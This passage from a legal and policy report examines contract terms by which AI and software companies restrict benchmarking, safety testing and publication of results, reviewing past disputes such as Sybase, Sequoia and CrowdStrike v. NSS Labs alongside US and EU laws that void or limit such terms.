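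The Decoder noted that Anthropic had not clarified whether OpenAI would still qualify for such access. Anthropic's commercial terms do not mention benchmarking or safety testing, so a competitor that wants to evaluate Claude has to rely on the company's public assurance or get its approval.

That summer the two companies also tested the safety of each other's publicly available models, which they announced on 27 August (Bloomberg Law, *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety*, 2025). Each gave the other API access to versions with fewer safeguards (Gülen, *OpenAI and Anthropic team up for joint AI safety study*, 2025). In the tests, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70% of the questions when they were unsure. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often but invented more answers.

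Anthropic withdrew a separate OpenAI team's access to Claude after this research. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the withdrawal was unrelated to the research. Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said he wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access.

The joint study shows that competitors can test each other's models and publish unflattering results despite clauses against building rival products. But each company could offer the other access to a leading model, which a university cannot offer Anthropic.

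Anthropic has also withdrawn access without accusing the customer of misusing Claude. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the coding tool company Windsurf, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's access. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, cited limited computing capacity and said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to OpenAI. OpenAI did not complete the purchase. An evaluation company that agreed to be bought by a rival developer might lose its access in the same way.

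### Exceptions for research

The output restrictions of OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXSI and Luma AI contain no exception for academic research. OpenAI's and Anthropic's restrictions apply only to work that competes with the company, which in practice protects many researchers, since they are not building products. But a university that releases a capable open model for free may still compete with a company that charges for one.

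OpenAI's *Terms & policies* says the company's sharing and publication policy covers "research access". That policy is part of the business agreement but ranks last if the documents conflict. A team could therefore cite it to argue that "compete" should not cover a research tool, but not to override the restriction itself.

Anthropic can expressly approve a use that its clause would otherwise forbid, and SpaceXSI can grant a right to train in an order form. An order can also lift Luma AI's publication ban, but the company's training ban is in a separate list and has no such exception.

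AI companies could help evaluators by letting customers train and release models that only grade or classify responses. But the companies can reasonably object that a competitor could use such a model to train a chatbot, by rewarding the responses it scores highly. If the grading model was trained on Claude's outputs, the competitor's chatbot could gain some of Claude's abilities.

This objection is much weaker when people supply the grades. The medical team's judge learns mostly from 1,000 hours of doctors' work, so a rival that used it would benefit more from the doctors' knowledge than from the chatbot's. An exception could cover judges and detectors whose labels come from people, and still let companies restrict those that copy a model's own verdicts. The 10,000 responses would need separate treatment, because a rival could train on the good ones directly. The team could give them to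 other researchers who agree not to use them to build a chatbot.

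## What happened when companies tried to enforce publication bans

Between 2002 and 2019, five technology companies had public disputes over contract terms that restricted testing or publication. No court enforced those terms against a tester, but two of the companies delayed research just by sending letters and emails. The companies sold software, voting machines or computer chips, so their disputes are only a guide to how a court might treat an AI company's terms.

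### Network Associates, 2003

Network Associates, which made McAfee antivirus software, put a notice on its disks and website barring customers from publishing product reviews or benchmark results without its permission. New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, began investigating after a review by the trade publication Network World, as Bowman reported in *Court* (2003). Spitzer then sued the company. According to CRN's *Judge Orders Network Associates To Drop Speech Ban*, he argued that the notice infringed freedom of speech and the right to fair use under copyright law.

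In January 2003 Justice Marilyn Shafer ruled for Spitzer and permanently barred the company from using the wording. She also required it to tell the attorney general before using any other language that banned reviews. She left damages to be decided later.

Shafer's reasons were narrower than Spitzer's. The computer scientist Ed Felten summarised them in Princeton CITP's *More on Court Tossing No-Reviews EULA Clause*. The notice referred to "rules and regulations", which could make customers think that a law outside the contract banned unauthorised reviews. No such law existed, so she ruled that the notice was a deceptive business practice. She also held that the ban was unenforceable, but Felten found no explanation of why. According to Law Journal Newsletters' *e-Commerce Docket Sheet* (2003), the reason was that the notice was separate from the software's licence agreement.

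A company can avoid both problems by putting a plainly worded ban in the licence itself, as Oracle does. The ruling also does not bind other courts, because the New York Supreme Court is a trial court, despite its name.

FindLaw's *N.Y. Case Calls Software License Speech Restrictions Into Question* (2003) called the decision novel and gave the vendors' argument that a reviewer who has to ask for consent will get the latest version and documentation, and should therefore write a more accurate review. But a vendor can offer reviewers both without keeping a right to refuse consent.

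### Sybase, 2005

Sybase used a benchmark clause against security research. In 2004 Next Generation Security Software (NGSS), a small British firm, found eight flaws in Sybase's main database product and reported them to the company. Sybase released a fixed version early the next year. NGSS usually waited three months after a fix before publishing the details. Vaas (2005), in *Sybase to Security Researchers*, reports that Sybase's notice told customers to expect the details on or after 21 March 2005 and thanked NGSS for its work.

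On 21 March, Sybase's lawyers wrote to NGSS that publishing details of bugs in Sybase ASE would be a "material breach". The licence for the product's developer edition banned disclosing the results of "benchmark or other performance tests" without written consent. David Litchfield, a founder of NGSS, confirmed in *Details of Sybase ASE bugs withheld* (2005) that Sybase wanted to keep the details secret indefinitely.

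Sybase read the clause on performance tests too broadly. Most of the flaws were buffer overflows, in which a program accepts more data than it has room for, and finding one does not measure a database's performance. Sybase could have replied that any test of how a program behaves is a performance test.

Sybase said it objected only to NGSS disclosing "highly specific details" of the flaws, not to it disclosing that they existed. Sybase had reason to worry about such details, because two years earlier the Slammer worm's author had copied some of Litchfield's sample code from a paper about a different flaw. NGSS had since stopped publishing such code.

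The two companies negotiated for about two weeks, and NGSS published its advisory on 5 April. In Vaas (2005), *Sybase Drops Gag Threat Against Security Research Co*, NGSS director Chris Anley said the advisory was 95% the same as the firm's first version. A Sybase vice president blamed the dispute on miscommunication. The companies' agreement covered only these flaws, so it did not settle whether a benchmark clause can cover a security report.

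### Sequoia, 2008

After New Jersey's presidential primary on 5 February 2008, Union County officials reported that some Sequoia voting machines had given incorrect party totals. State officials said the error had not affected the recorded votes, and Sequoia blamed poll workers. The county asked Felten and Andrew Appel, computer scientists at Princeton University, to examine the machines.

Princeton CITP's *Interesting Email from Sequoia* (2008) reproduces the warning a Sequoia vice president sent the two professors on 14 March. He wrote that the county would violate its licence if it gave them a machine. He also said Sequoia had hired lawyers to stop "any non-compliant analysis" and would act against the publication of reports on how the software behaved.

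The professors had not agreed to the licence, so Sequoia's contract claim was against the county. Sequoia would have needed a different claim against the professors, and the email referred vaguely to "intellectual property". Sequoia also threatened the county, and officials dropped the study on 18 March, as Mark reported in *N.J. Bows to Sequoia Pressure* (2008).

Appel was able to examine the machines anyway because of a 2004 lawsuit challenging New Jersey's use of voting machines that left no paper record for voters to check. In April 2008 the court ordered the state and Sequoia to give the plaintiffs' experts the machines and their source code, according to Princeton University's *NJ Voting Machines Lawsuit*. Sequoia said it would cooperate under a protective order, which limits what experts may do with confidential material. The company claimed that the court had recognised its rights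 in the software, according to eWeek's *Court Muddies Sequoia E-voting Evaluation*.

Appel's team did the evaluation that July and August. The judge at first suppressed their report, whose title begins "Insecurities and Inaccuracies". Princeton University dates its release to 17 October, seven months after Sequoia's email.

The order shows that a court can require a company to allow a test that the company says its licence forbids. It does not settle whether the licence could have stopped Union County from arranging the test on its own, and few researchers have a suitable lawsuit to join.

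### CrowdStrike and NSS Labs, 2017–2019

The security company CrowdStrike went further than Sybase and Sequoia and asked a court to stop a report by NSS Labs, which tested security products and sold the results. In April 2016 the two companies signed an agreement for a private test of Falcon, CrowdStrike's software for detecting attacks on computers. CrowdStrike thought the test was inaccurate, and a second round did not satisfy it. NSS then told CrowdStrike that it would also test Falcon publicly, and got the software through another company, Constellation.

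NSS planned to present its report at a large security conference that opened on 14 February 2017. According to the Orange County Business Journal's *CrowdStrike’s Effort to Block Industry Report Fails*, the report ranked Falcon 12th of 13 products and rated it "caution". CrowdStrike sued on 10 February. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware's *CrowdStrike, Inc. v. NSS Labs, Inc* (2017) explains why the judge rejected each of its three claims at that stage:

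1. **Breach of the signed agreement.** NSS had promised not to keep CrowdStrike's confidential information and use it for a public test. The judge was not convinced that it had done so. NSS may have broken a separate promise to return or destroy the software, but money could make up for that.
2. **Interference with Constellation's contract.** CrowdStrike's standard terms barred customers from giving others access and from "any competitive analysis". But NSS had never had to click through those terms, and the judge saw no evidence that it knew of Constellation's contract.
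3. **Theft of trade secrets.** The judge read the report and found no secrets in it. NSS had tested how well Falcon stopped attacks, not how it worked inside.

The judge added that CrowdStrike could publicly correct any wrong result. But if he wrongly blocked the report, NSS could hardly recover, because buyers would soon lose interest in a test of old software. He also thought the public had "a very real interest" in information about products. NSS published its report.

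This was a ruling on an emergency request, not a final judgment. The companies settled in May 2019, and NSS retracted the result and apologised, as Dark Reading reported in *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019). NSS said the test was incomplete and that it had not properly configured Falcon with its prevention features switched on.

NSS made this statement to end a lawsuit, so it is weaker evidence than an independent retest. But NSS identified a specific mistake, and CrowdStrike had complained since 2017 that NSS ran the test improperly. The judge called the data "likely true" that year. If NSS's later account is right, a misleading score went uncorrected for more than two years, which is what vendors fear when they ask for a veto. A requirement to publish the configuration might have exposed the mistake much sooner.

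### Intel, 2018

In August 2018 Intel released an update that protected its processors against a security flaw called Foreshadow. Under the update's licence, users could not "publish or provide any Software benchmark or comparison test results". Fixes for this kind of flaw can slow a processor down, and the ban would have stopped users from publishing measurements of the slowdown.

Debian, the volunteer project behind a widely used version of Linux, refused to distribute Intel's microcode update under a licence that banned publishing benchmarks. The Register (2018) reported the refusal on a Tuesday, and Bruce Perens, a well-known open-source developer, publicly accused Intel of trying to gag people. Intel had backed down by Thursday. It neither explained the ban nor apologised, according to bit-tech's *Intel backtracks on benchmark-banning microcode licence* (2018).

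Nobody sued or alleged a breach, so the episode did not test whether the ban was enforceable. Debian had unusual leverage because Intel needed distributors to get the fix to users. A university team has much less to withhold from an AI company.

### Proving an agreement and a loss

A company that sues a tester for breach has to prove that the tester agreed to the terms. This was a problem for CrowdStrike, because NSS had got the software from someone else. AI companies are in a better position, because most testers need an account. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), the computer scientist Peter Henderson and the law professor Mark Lemley call the current requirements for a valid online contract minimal and say that many AI companies meet them. But they also found exceptions, including at least one other website that offered the image generator Stable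 Diffusion with no terms on the page. A tester who used that site could argue, as NSS did, that it had never agreed to any terms.

The company must also prove that the breach cost it money, since contract law normally compensates for provable losses. Publication bans appeal to companies partly because truth is a defence to defamation but not to breach of contract. But a loss caused by a true report is awkward to prove.

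Suppose the medical team from the earlier example publishes its finding that 30 of 500 answers were dangerous, and a hospital then cancels a $200,000 subscription. To recover the lost income, the company would have to show that the hospital cancelled because of the report rather than the price or a rival product. It would also need a contract that lets it claim lost profits, but many of its own standard terms may rule out such claims. And it would have to argue in public that the hospital cancelled because it learned something true about the product.

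Customers usually own the responses, which creates a further problem for output restrictions. Henderson and Lemley argue that a company that claims no ownership of the responses will struggle to show how someone's use of them harmed it. They cite a 2024 case in which the social media company X sued Bright Data for collecting public posts. The court held that X could not show an injury because the posts belonged to its users.

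### Stopping a report before it appears

A company that cannot prove much loss may prefer to ask for an injunction. US courts are generally reluctant to stop people from speaking in advance, partly because of the constitutional protection for free speech. The judge in the NSS case did not need to rely on that protection. He used the ordinary test for an emergency order, which asks whether:

- the company is likely to win its case
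- it would suffer harm that nobody could later repair
- the order would hurt the other side more
- the order would serve the public interest

The judge's reasoning on the last three points would help most AI testers. An AI company can answer a bad score on its own website the same day, and it may replace the model within months, so a report that waits for a trial could be useless by the time it appears. But a tester could lose on the first point. NSS persuaded the judge that its public report did not use what it had learned in private, whereas a Cognition enterprise customer who published a score for Devin would have broken an express promise not to.

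Courts can also refuse to enforce a term that is contrary to public policy, meaning too harmful to the public. They might well refuse to enforce a ban on reporting an AI system's dangerous medical advice. In some places a tester can cite a statute that voids such terms, but elsewhere the argument's success depends heavily on the judge.

Henderson and Lemley think the public policy argument is strongest against terms that stop customers from competing. They are more sympathetic to narrow rules against misuse, such as a ban on generating defamation. An AI company would probably call its ban on jailbreaking one of these rules. The tester would answer that it broke the safeguards to report that they were weak. Henderson and Lemley warn that such rules can deter honest research without stopping bad actors, and note that Meta's rule against circumventing safety measures in Llama 3.2 had no exception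 for good-faith research.

### When copyright law displaces a contract

Contract law in the United States is mostly state law, and federal copyright law overrides, or "preempts," state law that conflicts with it or creates equivalent rights. Congress left some things, such as facts and ideas, free for anyone to copy. If a website could ban copying them through its terms of service, it would have a private copyright that Congress had refused to grant.

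Federal courts disagree about how far this argument goes:

| Case | What the company wanted to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996) | Commercial use of a database, against the licence packaged with it | The contract stood, because an agreement between two parties is not equivalent to a copyright |
| *ML Genius v. Google* (2022) | Google's display of song lyrics copied from Genius's website | Copyright law displaced the contract claim |
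| *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024) | The collection and sale of public posts | Copyright law displaced the claims, because X was trying to create its own copyright system |

Many courts follow *ProCD*, but the appeals courts that cover New York, Michigan and some other states have rejected its approach, and the one that covers California may have too.

Bans on training are the easiest to challenge. Henderson and Lemley compare them to the restriction in the *Genius* case, since the AI company probably has no copyright in the model's responses but wants to control who copies and reuses them. The same reasoning might help a tester who wants to publish transcripts. For example, Google Cloud's rule against sharing the output of some preview products looks quite similar to a copyright.

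The argument is much weaker for a ban on publishing a score. The statement "30 of 500 answers were dangerous" copies nothing from the model. A ban on publishing it restricts what the tester may say about a product, and copyright doesn't give anyone the right to control that. A tester would probably do better to rely on public policy.

### Why a weak threat can still work

Union County gave up its study four days after Sequoia's email to the professors, though no judge had looked at the licence. Anyone who receives such a letter must weigh the cost of a lawsuit against the value of one report. Even a tester who expects to win must pay a lawyer and may wait years for a decision. Anley told Vaas that NGSS's staff had mortgages to pay and did not want large companies to threaten them, "whether theyve got a case or not".

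Someone else often decides whether a researcher can publish. If an AI company writes to the medical team's university, the university's lawyers will see a definite risk and no benefit to their own office. They might ask the team to wait or to remove the company's name. Many people also feel they should keep to a contract even if no court would enforce it, according to research by the legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan that Henderson and Lemley cite.

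Henderson and Lemley say they have personally seen AI companies threaten to enforce their terms. Some companies threatened researchers who had published results the companies disliked, and accused them of distilling their models. Henderson and Lemley give no names or numbers, so we can't tell how common this is. The older disputes are not a representative sample either, because cases in which a tester quietly gives in don't get reported.

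Publicity can weaken a company's threat. Intel backed down within days of the first report, and Sybase negotiated while the security community complained about its letter. But a tester who goes public needs to be confident that the company won't retaliate, and an AI company can easily retaliate.

A company can close a tester's account without proving anything, including that the tester agreed to its terms or caused it a loss. The tester must then complain, go to arbitration or find another way to access the model. If the medical team loses access halfway through its 500 questions, it has no finding to publish. Winning a dispute a year later would not help much if the company had retired the model by then.

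### Are AI companies' terms a mirage?

Henderson and Lemley call these terms a "mirage" because companies and policymakers treat them as a strong legal tool when they may not be one. They begin by noting that a software licence is powerful partly because the customer would infringe copyright without it. But US copyright requires a human author, and the model generates the responses. Henderson and Lemley doubt that the weights qualify either, because an automated training process sets their values. The company may therefore have nothing to license and have only its contract to rely on.

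That leaves it with the problems of loss, public policy and preemption. The contract also doesn't bind a stranger who finds the responses online. Other laws offer little help:

- **Hacking law.** In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people with lawful access to a computer system do not commit federal computer fraud merely by breaking its rules of use. Henderson and Lemley think it would be a stretch to call jailbreaking hacking, although some other scholars think the law might apply.
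- **Rules against breaking digital locks.** The US Copyright Office took the position in 2024 that bypassing a model's safeguards is not the kind of circumvention that copyright law forbids.
- **Trespass.** In California, the company would have to show damage to its property, such as its servers, and not just to its business.

Henderson and Lemley found that, as of 2025, no model creator had tried to enforce such terms by seeking damages or an injunction, though some had suspended accounts. The companies had many possible defendants, such as people who used Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of others without their consent. San Francisco's city attorney sued the owners of websites that misused open models in this way, but the models' creators did not.

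The finding covers the period up to its publication, so there may have been later lawsuits. Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access in August 2025, which fits the same pattern.

The lack of lawsuits is weaker evidence than it first appears. Companies may have stayed out of court because they expected to lose, as Henderson and Lemley suspect, or because closing accounts was enough for them. Henderson and Lemley also suggest that companies may have worried about their own training data. AI companies train their models on other people's websites, some of which forbid it in their terms, so a company that persuaded a court to enforce such terms strictly could lose access to that data.

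That explanation does not apply to publication bans, because a ruling that Luma AI may stop a customer from publishing a benchmark would not make it harder for Luma AI to collect training data. Most of the "mirage" argument concerns who may copy and reuse a model's outputs or weights, so it leaves publication bans in a stronger legal position than training bans. Henderson and Lemley accept that some terms may well be enforceable against people who actually agreed to them.

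### Signed agreements are harder to escape

The best reply to Henderson and Lemley is that invited testers have different contracts. Testers who have signed an NDA can't easily claim not to have known its terms. They have usually received something valuable in return, such as early access, and may have negotiated the wording with a lawyer's help. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data*, the judge said he was not concerned with "an arm's length contract between two sophisticated parties". His ruling against terms imposed on millions of users may therefore be little help to an organisation like METR.

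NDAs can also protect real secrets. Trade secret law has avoided preemption, and Henderson and Lemley note that a company's claim to secrecy depends on an enforceable contract. An injunction against disclosing a secret is also easier to justify than one against publishing a bad score, because a company can rebut the score but cannot undo the disclosure of an unreleased model's design.

The later history of the NSS case supports this. Tyz Law Group, which represented CrowdStrike, reports in *Injunction & Public Apology* that the company went back to court to enforce the 2019 settlement less than a year after it was reached, and won an injunction and its legal fees. The account comes from the winning side and does not describe what NSS had done. But CrowdStrike had failed to stop a report in 2017, and it apparently succeeded in court once it had a signed promise covering the conduct it objected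 to.

A signed contract restricts only what it covers. CrowdStrike also had a signed contract in 2017, and neither side disputed its validity. The company failed to stop the report because the judge was not convinced that NSS had used confidential information from the private test. An invited AI tester who repeats a test through an ordinary account after release could similarly argue that the published results do not use confidential information.

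OpenAI's published supplier terms require approval for every publication, whereas CrowdStrike's agreement tied its restriction to confidential information. A supplier that published without OpenAI's approval would therefore find it hard to deny a breach. It could still dispute the loss, or argue that public policy protects a warning about a serious danger, but it would be asking a court to excuse it from a promise it had knowingly made.

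## Laws that void or limit terms against publishing

A statute can void a whole class of contract terms in advance, whereas a court rules on one contract at a time, often only after a tester has risked a breach. US law voids terms that restrict individual customers' reviews and, more thoroughly, terms that restrict what people can publish about health-record software. European law protects some kinds of testing and lets consumers challenge unfair terms. Some of these laws protect certain AI testers, although legislators did not write them for AI evaluations.

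### Reviews by individual customers

The Consumer Review Fairness Act took effect in December 2016. It followed a public backlash over contract clauses that merchants used to stop customers from criticising them online, according to Barnes's (2023) law review article on the Act's limits.

The Act, which is now part of the U.S. Code, protects any "review, performance assessment of, or other similar analysis of" a company's goods, services or conduct. A benchmark score is a performance assessment in the ordinary sense of the words. A contract term that restricts such a review is void if the following conditions hold:

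- The company uses the contract, which has standardised terms, to sell or lease its goods or services.
- The customer is an individual who had no meaningful opportunity to negotiate those terms.
- The term prohibits or restricts the customer's review, penalises it, or takes more than a non-exclusive licence to its content.

The Act voids the term from the day the contract begins and makes it unlawful even to offer a contract that contains it. Network Associates lost in 2003 because its notice misled customers, but the Act also voids plainly worded bans.

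A company may still stop customers from disclosing trade secrets or commercial information that is confidential and "obtained from a person". A failure rate that a customer calculates from her own questions is hard to describe that way. The Act also lets a company ban content that contains viruses or "other potentially damaging computer code, processes, programs". An AI company might try to apply this provision to a report that prints working jailbreak prompts, so a cautious tester would leave them out.

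The Act protects what a customer says about a product but does not mention a right to test one. A customer could argue that a testing ban also "restricts" the assessment, because nobody can assess performance without measuring it. This argument is fairly strong against a clause like Cohere's, which forbids all benchmarking. It is weaker against a rule on jailbreaking, because the company can say the rule exists to prevent misuse and applies even to people who never publish anything.

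### Three testers under the Act

Suppose a nurse pays for a chatbot subscription, asks it 500 medical questions and writes online that 30 of the answers were dangerous. Under the Act, a term that forbade her review would be void. Luma AI's standard terms ban publishing benchmarks and apply to individuals as well as organisations. The ban therefore appears to be void against individual subscribers, and offering them a contract that contains it also appears to be unlawful. A user with a free account has a weaker case, because the company could argue that it was not selling her anything.

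If the nurse had used a program to send her questions, the company could still close her account for that reason. If it gave her review as the reason, she could argue that closing the account was a penalty, which the Act forbids, although a court might read "penalty or fee" to mean only money.

A university laboratory with a business account has less protection, because the Act protects individuals who are parties to the contract, and here the party is the university. *The Consumer Review Fairness Act May Require Changes to Your Online Terms*, a guide by the law firm ZwillGen, concludes for the same reason that the Act likely does not cover contracts between businesses. Cognition's publication ban is in its enterprise terms, so the Act probably does little for the customers bound by the ban.

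A doctoral student who opens an account in her own name might have more protection than her university. The Act's definition covers an "individual" rather than a "consumer", regardless of why she bought the service. She could therefore argue that the Act protects her even if she accepted a company's business terms and used the account for research.

The Act does not cover an invited tester's negotiated NDA, because the parties had a real opportunity to change the terms. Barnes argues that the Act does not reach settlement agreements, contrasting them with standard contracts, and the same reasoning applies to an NDA that a tester's lawyer has negotiated. The Act also excludes contracts with employees and independent contractors, so it probably does not cover a tester whom the company pays for the work.

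A standard bug bounty NDA is a closer case. Participants, like subscribers, usually cannot negotiate the terms, but the company is not selling them anything, and that alone probably puts the NDA outside the Act.

### Enforcement so far

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general enforce the Act. In one group of cases, the FTC reached proposed settlements with A Waldron HVAC, National Floors Direct and LVTR. The first two had to tell customers by email or letter that the challenged terms were void, and LVTR had to post a notice on its website for a year. A dealer guide from NADA, the car dealers' trade association, dates the LVTR case to 8 May 2019.

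These companies serviced heating systems, sold flooring and ran horse rides, so the cases did not test how the Act applies to a software benchmark. But the same remedies would be easy to apply to an AI company, which could email every subscriber to say that its publication ban was void.

The Act does not expressly let customers sue, so the nurse would mainly use it as a defence. California's similar law for consumer contracts, section 1670.8 of its Civil Code, does let consumers sue. The penalty of up to $2,500 for a first violation is trivial for a large AI company, but penalties could add up because a standard contract can have millions of customers.

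### A model law that few states adopted

An earlier attempt to protect software reviewers was in some ways broader. The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA) was a model law on software contracts that each US state could adopt. Critics feared it would help companies enforce terms that customers had barely seen. In 2002 its drafters amended it so that a contract could not stop an end user from engaging in "otherwise lawful public discussion" of the product.

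This protection was not limited to individuals, so a university could have relied on it. But it applied only where a copy of the product was generally available in its final form. That excludes tests before release, and it fits a hosted AI model poorly because the customer never receives a copy. Under the amendment, companies could also still enforce their rights under trade secret and defamation law.

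Only Virginia and Maryland enacted UCITA, both before the 2002 amendments, so a tester in either state would need to check whether the state has since adopted this amendment. The drafters stopped promoting the model law in 2003.

### Gag clauses in health-record software

Legislators put the strictest limits on terms against publishing in contracts for the software that hospitals use to keep patients' records. A badly designed screen can lead a doctor to order the wrong drug, and other hospitals with the same software may have the same problem. In 2011 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, part of the National Academies, warned that nondisclosure and confidentiality clauses could stop users from sharing information about such hazards, including screenshots of risky designs.

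In 2015 Politico obtained 11 contracts between healthcare providers in three states and six large vendors, including Epic and Cerner. According to MedCity News, all but one contained a restrictive clause. RealClearHealth's *Overcoming Contractual Barriers To EHR Research* (2015) disputed that these were "gag clauses". It reported that lawyers who had negotiated hundreds of such contracts had seen none that banned criticism. Doctors could criticise the software as long as they didn't break the terms on confidentiality and intellectual property.

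This objection applies more to the name than to the problem itself. A doctor who may call a screen dangerous but may not show it can't share her best evidence. SpaceXSI's enterprise terms could have a similar effect, since they do not ban criticism of Grok but treat "performance information" as confidential.

In *Assessing the Status Quo of EHR Accessibility, Usability, and Knowledge Dissemination* (2018), Khairat, Coleman and colleagues asked health informatics professionals whether they could publish screenshots with the results of usability tests. Of 126 respondents, 63% said no, 21% said they could publish freely, 7% needed permission and 9% were unsure. One hospital's chief informatics officer said that his vendor had a document setting out the limits, but "I'm not allowed to share the document".

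Only about 4% of the roughly 3,000 people who were sent the survey replied, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. Vendors' contracts were not the only cause of restrictions. About half the respondents whose hospitals used open-source or in-house software also reported them, which suggests that some hospitals were cautious without a vendor requiring it.

### The Cures Act rule

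Congress addressed gag clauses in the 21st Century Cures Act. To have their products certified, developers must now meet a U.S. Code requirement not to "prohibit or restrict communication" about subjects such as usability. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, proposed the detailed rule in 2019. WBUR (2019) reported that no official count of gag clauses existed at the time, and that ONC asked the public how common they were.

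The final rule, in eCFR's *§ 170.403 Communications*, protects communications about six subjects:

- the usability of the software
- its ability to exchange data with other systems
- its security
- users' experiences with it
- the developer's business practices on exchanging health data
- how a user has used the software

Reports to certain bodies have the strongest protection. A developer may not stop anyone from telling a government agency, an accreditation organisation or a patient safety organisation about an unsafe condition, even if the report contains trade secrets. The same protection covers legally required disclosures and reports to agencies about cybersecurity threats or unlawful practices.

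The rule lists the only restrictions a developer may impose on other communications, including publication. Suppose a certified record system includes an AI feature that suggests answers to patients' questions, and the medical team from the earlier example finds 30 dangerous suggestions in 500 tests.

| What the developer may restrict | Effect on the team's report |
|---|---|
| Communications by its own employees and contractors | None, unless the developer hired the team |
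| Details of parts that users cannot see | The team may have to leave out source code or internal design documents |
| Disclosure of its intellectual property, no further than necessary | The team may still show a portion of the product that counts as fair use under copyright law |
| Altered or excessive screenshots and video | The team may add notes to its images and use as many as it needs to explain the problem |
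| Knowledge gained solely from testing before release | The team may have to wait until the product is on the market |

The last restriction resembles an NDA for an invited tester, but it ends when the model is released. After that, the developer may restrict communications about the six subjects only in the other four ways. Under OpenAI's published supplier terms, by contrast, a tester still needs written approval after the model is public. If the medical team found a danger before release, it could not publish the finding but could still report it to a government agency with all the confidential details.

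The rule is broader than the Consumer Review Fairness Act because it applies to "any contract or agreement", including a negotiated one. ONC's *Certification Companion Guide* (2020) says the rule protects anyone except the developer's own staff, contractors and consultants. A university can therefore rely on it. The guide also says the rule protects people against retaliation and intimidation, though a developer may still sue over a false statement.

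A developer that enforces a forbidden clause risks losing its certification. This threat is serious because hospitals must use certified technology to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026).

### AI inside certified health software

The rule covers AI features in certified software, although it does not mention AI. The ONC guide counts clinical decision support, alerts and error handling as aspects of usability. It also protects information about how a product "did not function as was represented by the developer". The medical team's 30 dangerous suggestions would fit both descriptions.

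The guide treats algorithms that run in the background as parts that users cannot see, so the developer might stop the team from explaining the hidden instructions or the model's design. The team could still publish what the AI feature told patients.

ONC's *The Communications Condition of Certification* (2022), a plain-language explainer for researchers and hospitals, stresses that the rule applies only to certified products. The rule doesn't cover an ordinary ChatGPT or Grok account, even if a doctor uses it at work, or an uncertified AI tool that a vendor sells alongside its certified record system. It also wouldn't protect a hospital from the terms of a separate contract with an AI company, unless that company is itself a certified developer.

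ONC has recently reduced its other requirements for AI in health records. ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025) proposed a large set of cuts but did not list the communications condition for change. ONC published a narrower final version on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 28 December. According to National Law Review, the final version removes requirements for developers to support "source attributes", which are facts about a decision-support tool such as how its developer built and tested it. It also lets developers attest to their process for certain safety-related designs instead of having to test the designs with users and report the results.

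These cuts make outside reports more valuable, because developers will have to disclose less themselves. They may also make some facts easier to keep secret. If a developer removes a page that told users how it had validated an AI tool, it could argue that it may now restrict disclosure of that information because users can no longer see it.

### Did the rule change what researchers publish?

The best available measure suggests that the rule had little effect at first. The American Medical Association's *Can physicians openly discuss EHR issues?* (2025) summarises a 2023 study by Bapna, Miller and Ratwani, which found screenshots in 7.6% of journal articles about the usability and safety of electronic health records before the rule and 7.5% after it. Over the same period, the share of articles that would have benefited from screenshots nearly doubled.

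The study may have come too early to detect a change, because an article can take years to reach print. It also looked only at screenshots, so it could not show whether researchers described problems more frankly in words. But the rule gave researchers an explicit right to publish screenshots, so an effect should have been easiest to find there. The American Medical Association thinks hospital leaders, vendors and journal editors need to know more about the rule. A university lawyer who has not heard of it may give the same cautious advice as before.

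### Testing rights and unfair terms in Europe

In European law, Article 5(3) of Directive 2009/24/EC addresses testing rather than publication. It lets a person with the right to use a copy of a computer program "observe, study or test the functioning of the program" without the owner's permission. They must do so to work out the ideas and principles behind the program, and while running it in ways the licence already allows. Article 8 voids any contract term to the contrary.

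The EU's highest court applied this right in *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2012). World Programming had bought copies of SAS's statistics software and studied how they behaved in order to write a competing program. The court held that SAS could not use its licence to prevent this study, as long as World Programming did not infringe SAS's copyright.

This right probably does not apply to a hosted AI model, because a subscriber has no copy of it. She may have a copy of the company's phone app, but studying the app would reveal little about why the model gives dangerous advice.

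A tester who downloads a model has a better argument, because she has a copy. But it is debatable whether a model's weights are a "computer program", as they are numbers that a separate program reads. It is also unclear whether measuring how often a model fails counts as determining its "ideas and principles". Even if the right applies, it covers only the test and does not expressly protect publication.

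EU consumer law could apply to the publication ban itself. Under Directive 93/13/EEC, a term that the parties did not negotiate individually is unfair if it is contrary to good faith and creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. An unfair term does not bind the consumer. The directive's list of examples does not include publication bans, so a court would have to apply the general test. Courts consider, among other things, whether a company dealing fairly could expect the consumer to have agreed to the term in a negotiation. A subscriber seems unlikely to agree to keep quiet about dangerous answers.

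In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) applied this body of law to six AI services: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat. Two people read each service's consumer terms and answered 59 questions about them, and an adjudicator settled their disagreements. None of the companies gave any assurance about accuracy or performance, yet all the terms made users responsible for whether the outputs met the company's rules. Pandit and colleagues concluded that the terms were potentially unfair.

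Their questions covered reverse engineering and training models on outputs, but not publishing test results. Their findings still help a consumer who wants to challenge a publication ban, because customers need other people's test results more if a company promises nothing about accuracy.

Like the US Act, the directive does not help a university, because a consumer must be a natural person acting outside her trade, business or profession. This also excludes a doctoral student who tests a chatbot for her research, even if she pays with her own card. The nurse would probably qualify if she tested the chatbot out of personal curiosity, but not if she did it for her hospital. Pandit and colleagues excluded enterprise terms from their study, so their findings do not cover the contracts that most organisations accept.

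### Tesla's agreement with its test drivers

A regulator can pressure a company over its terms even when no law voids them. In 2021 Tesla let selected customers try an unfinished version of its "Full Self-Driving" software on public roads. They had to sign an NDA that reportedly limited what unfavorable information they could share about the software.

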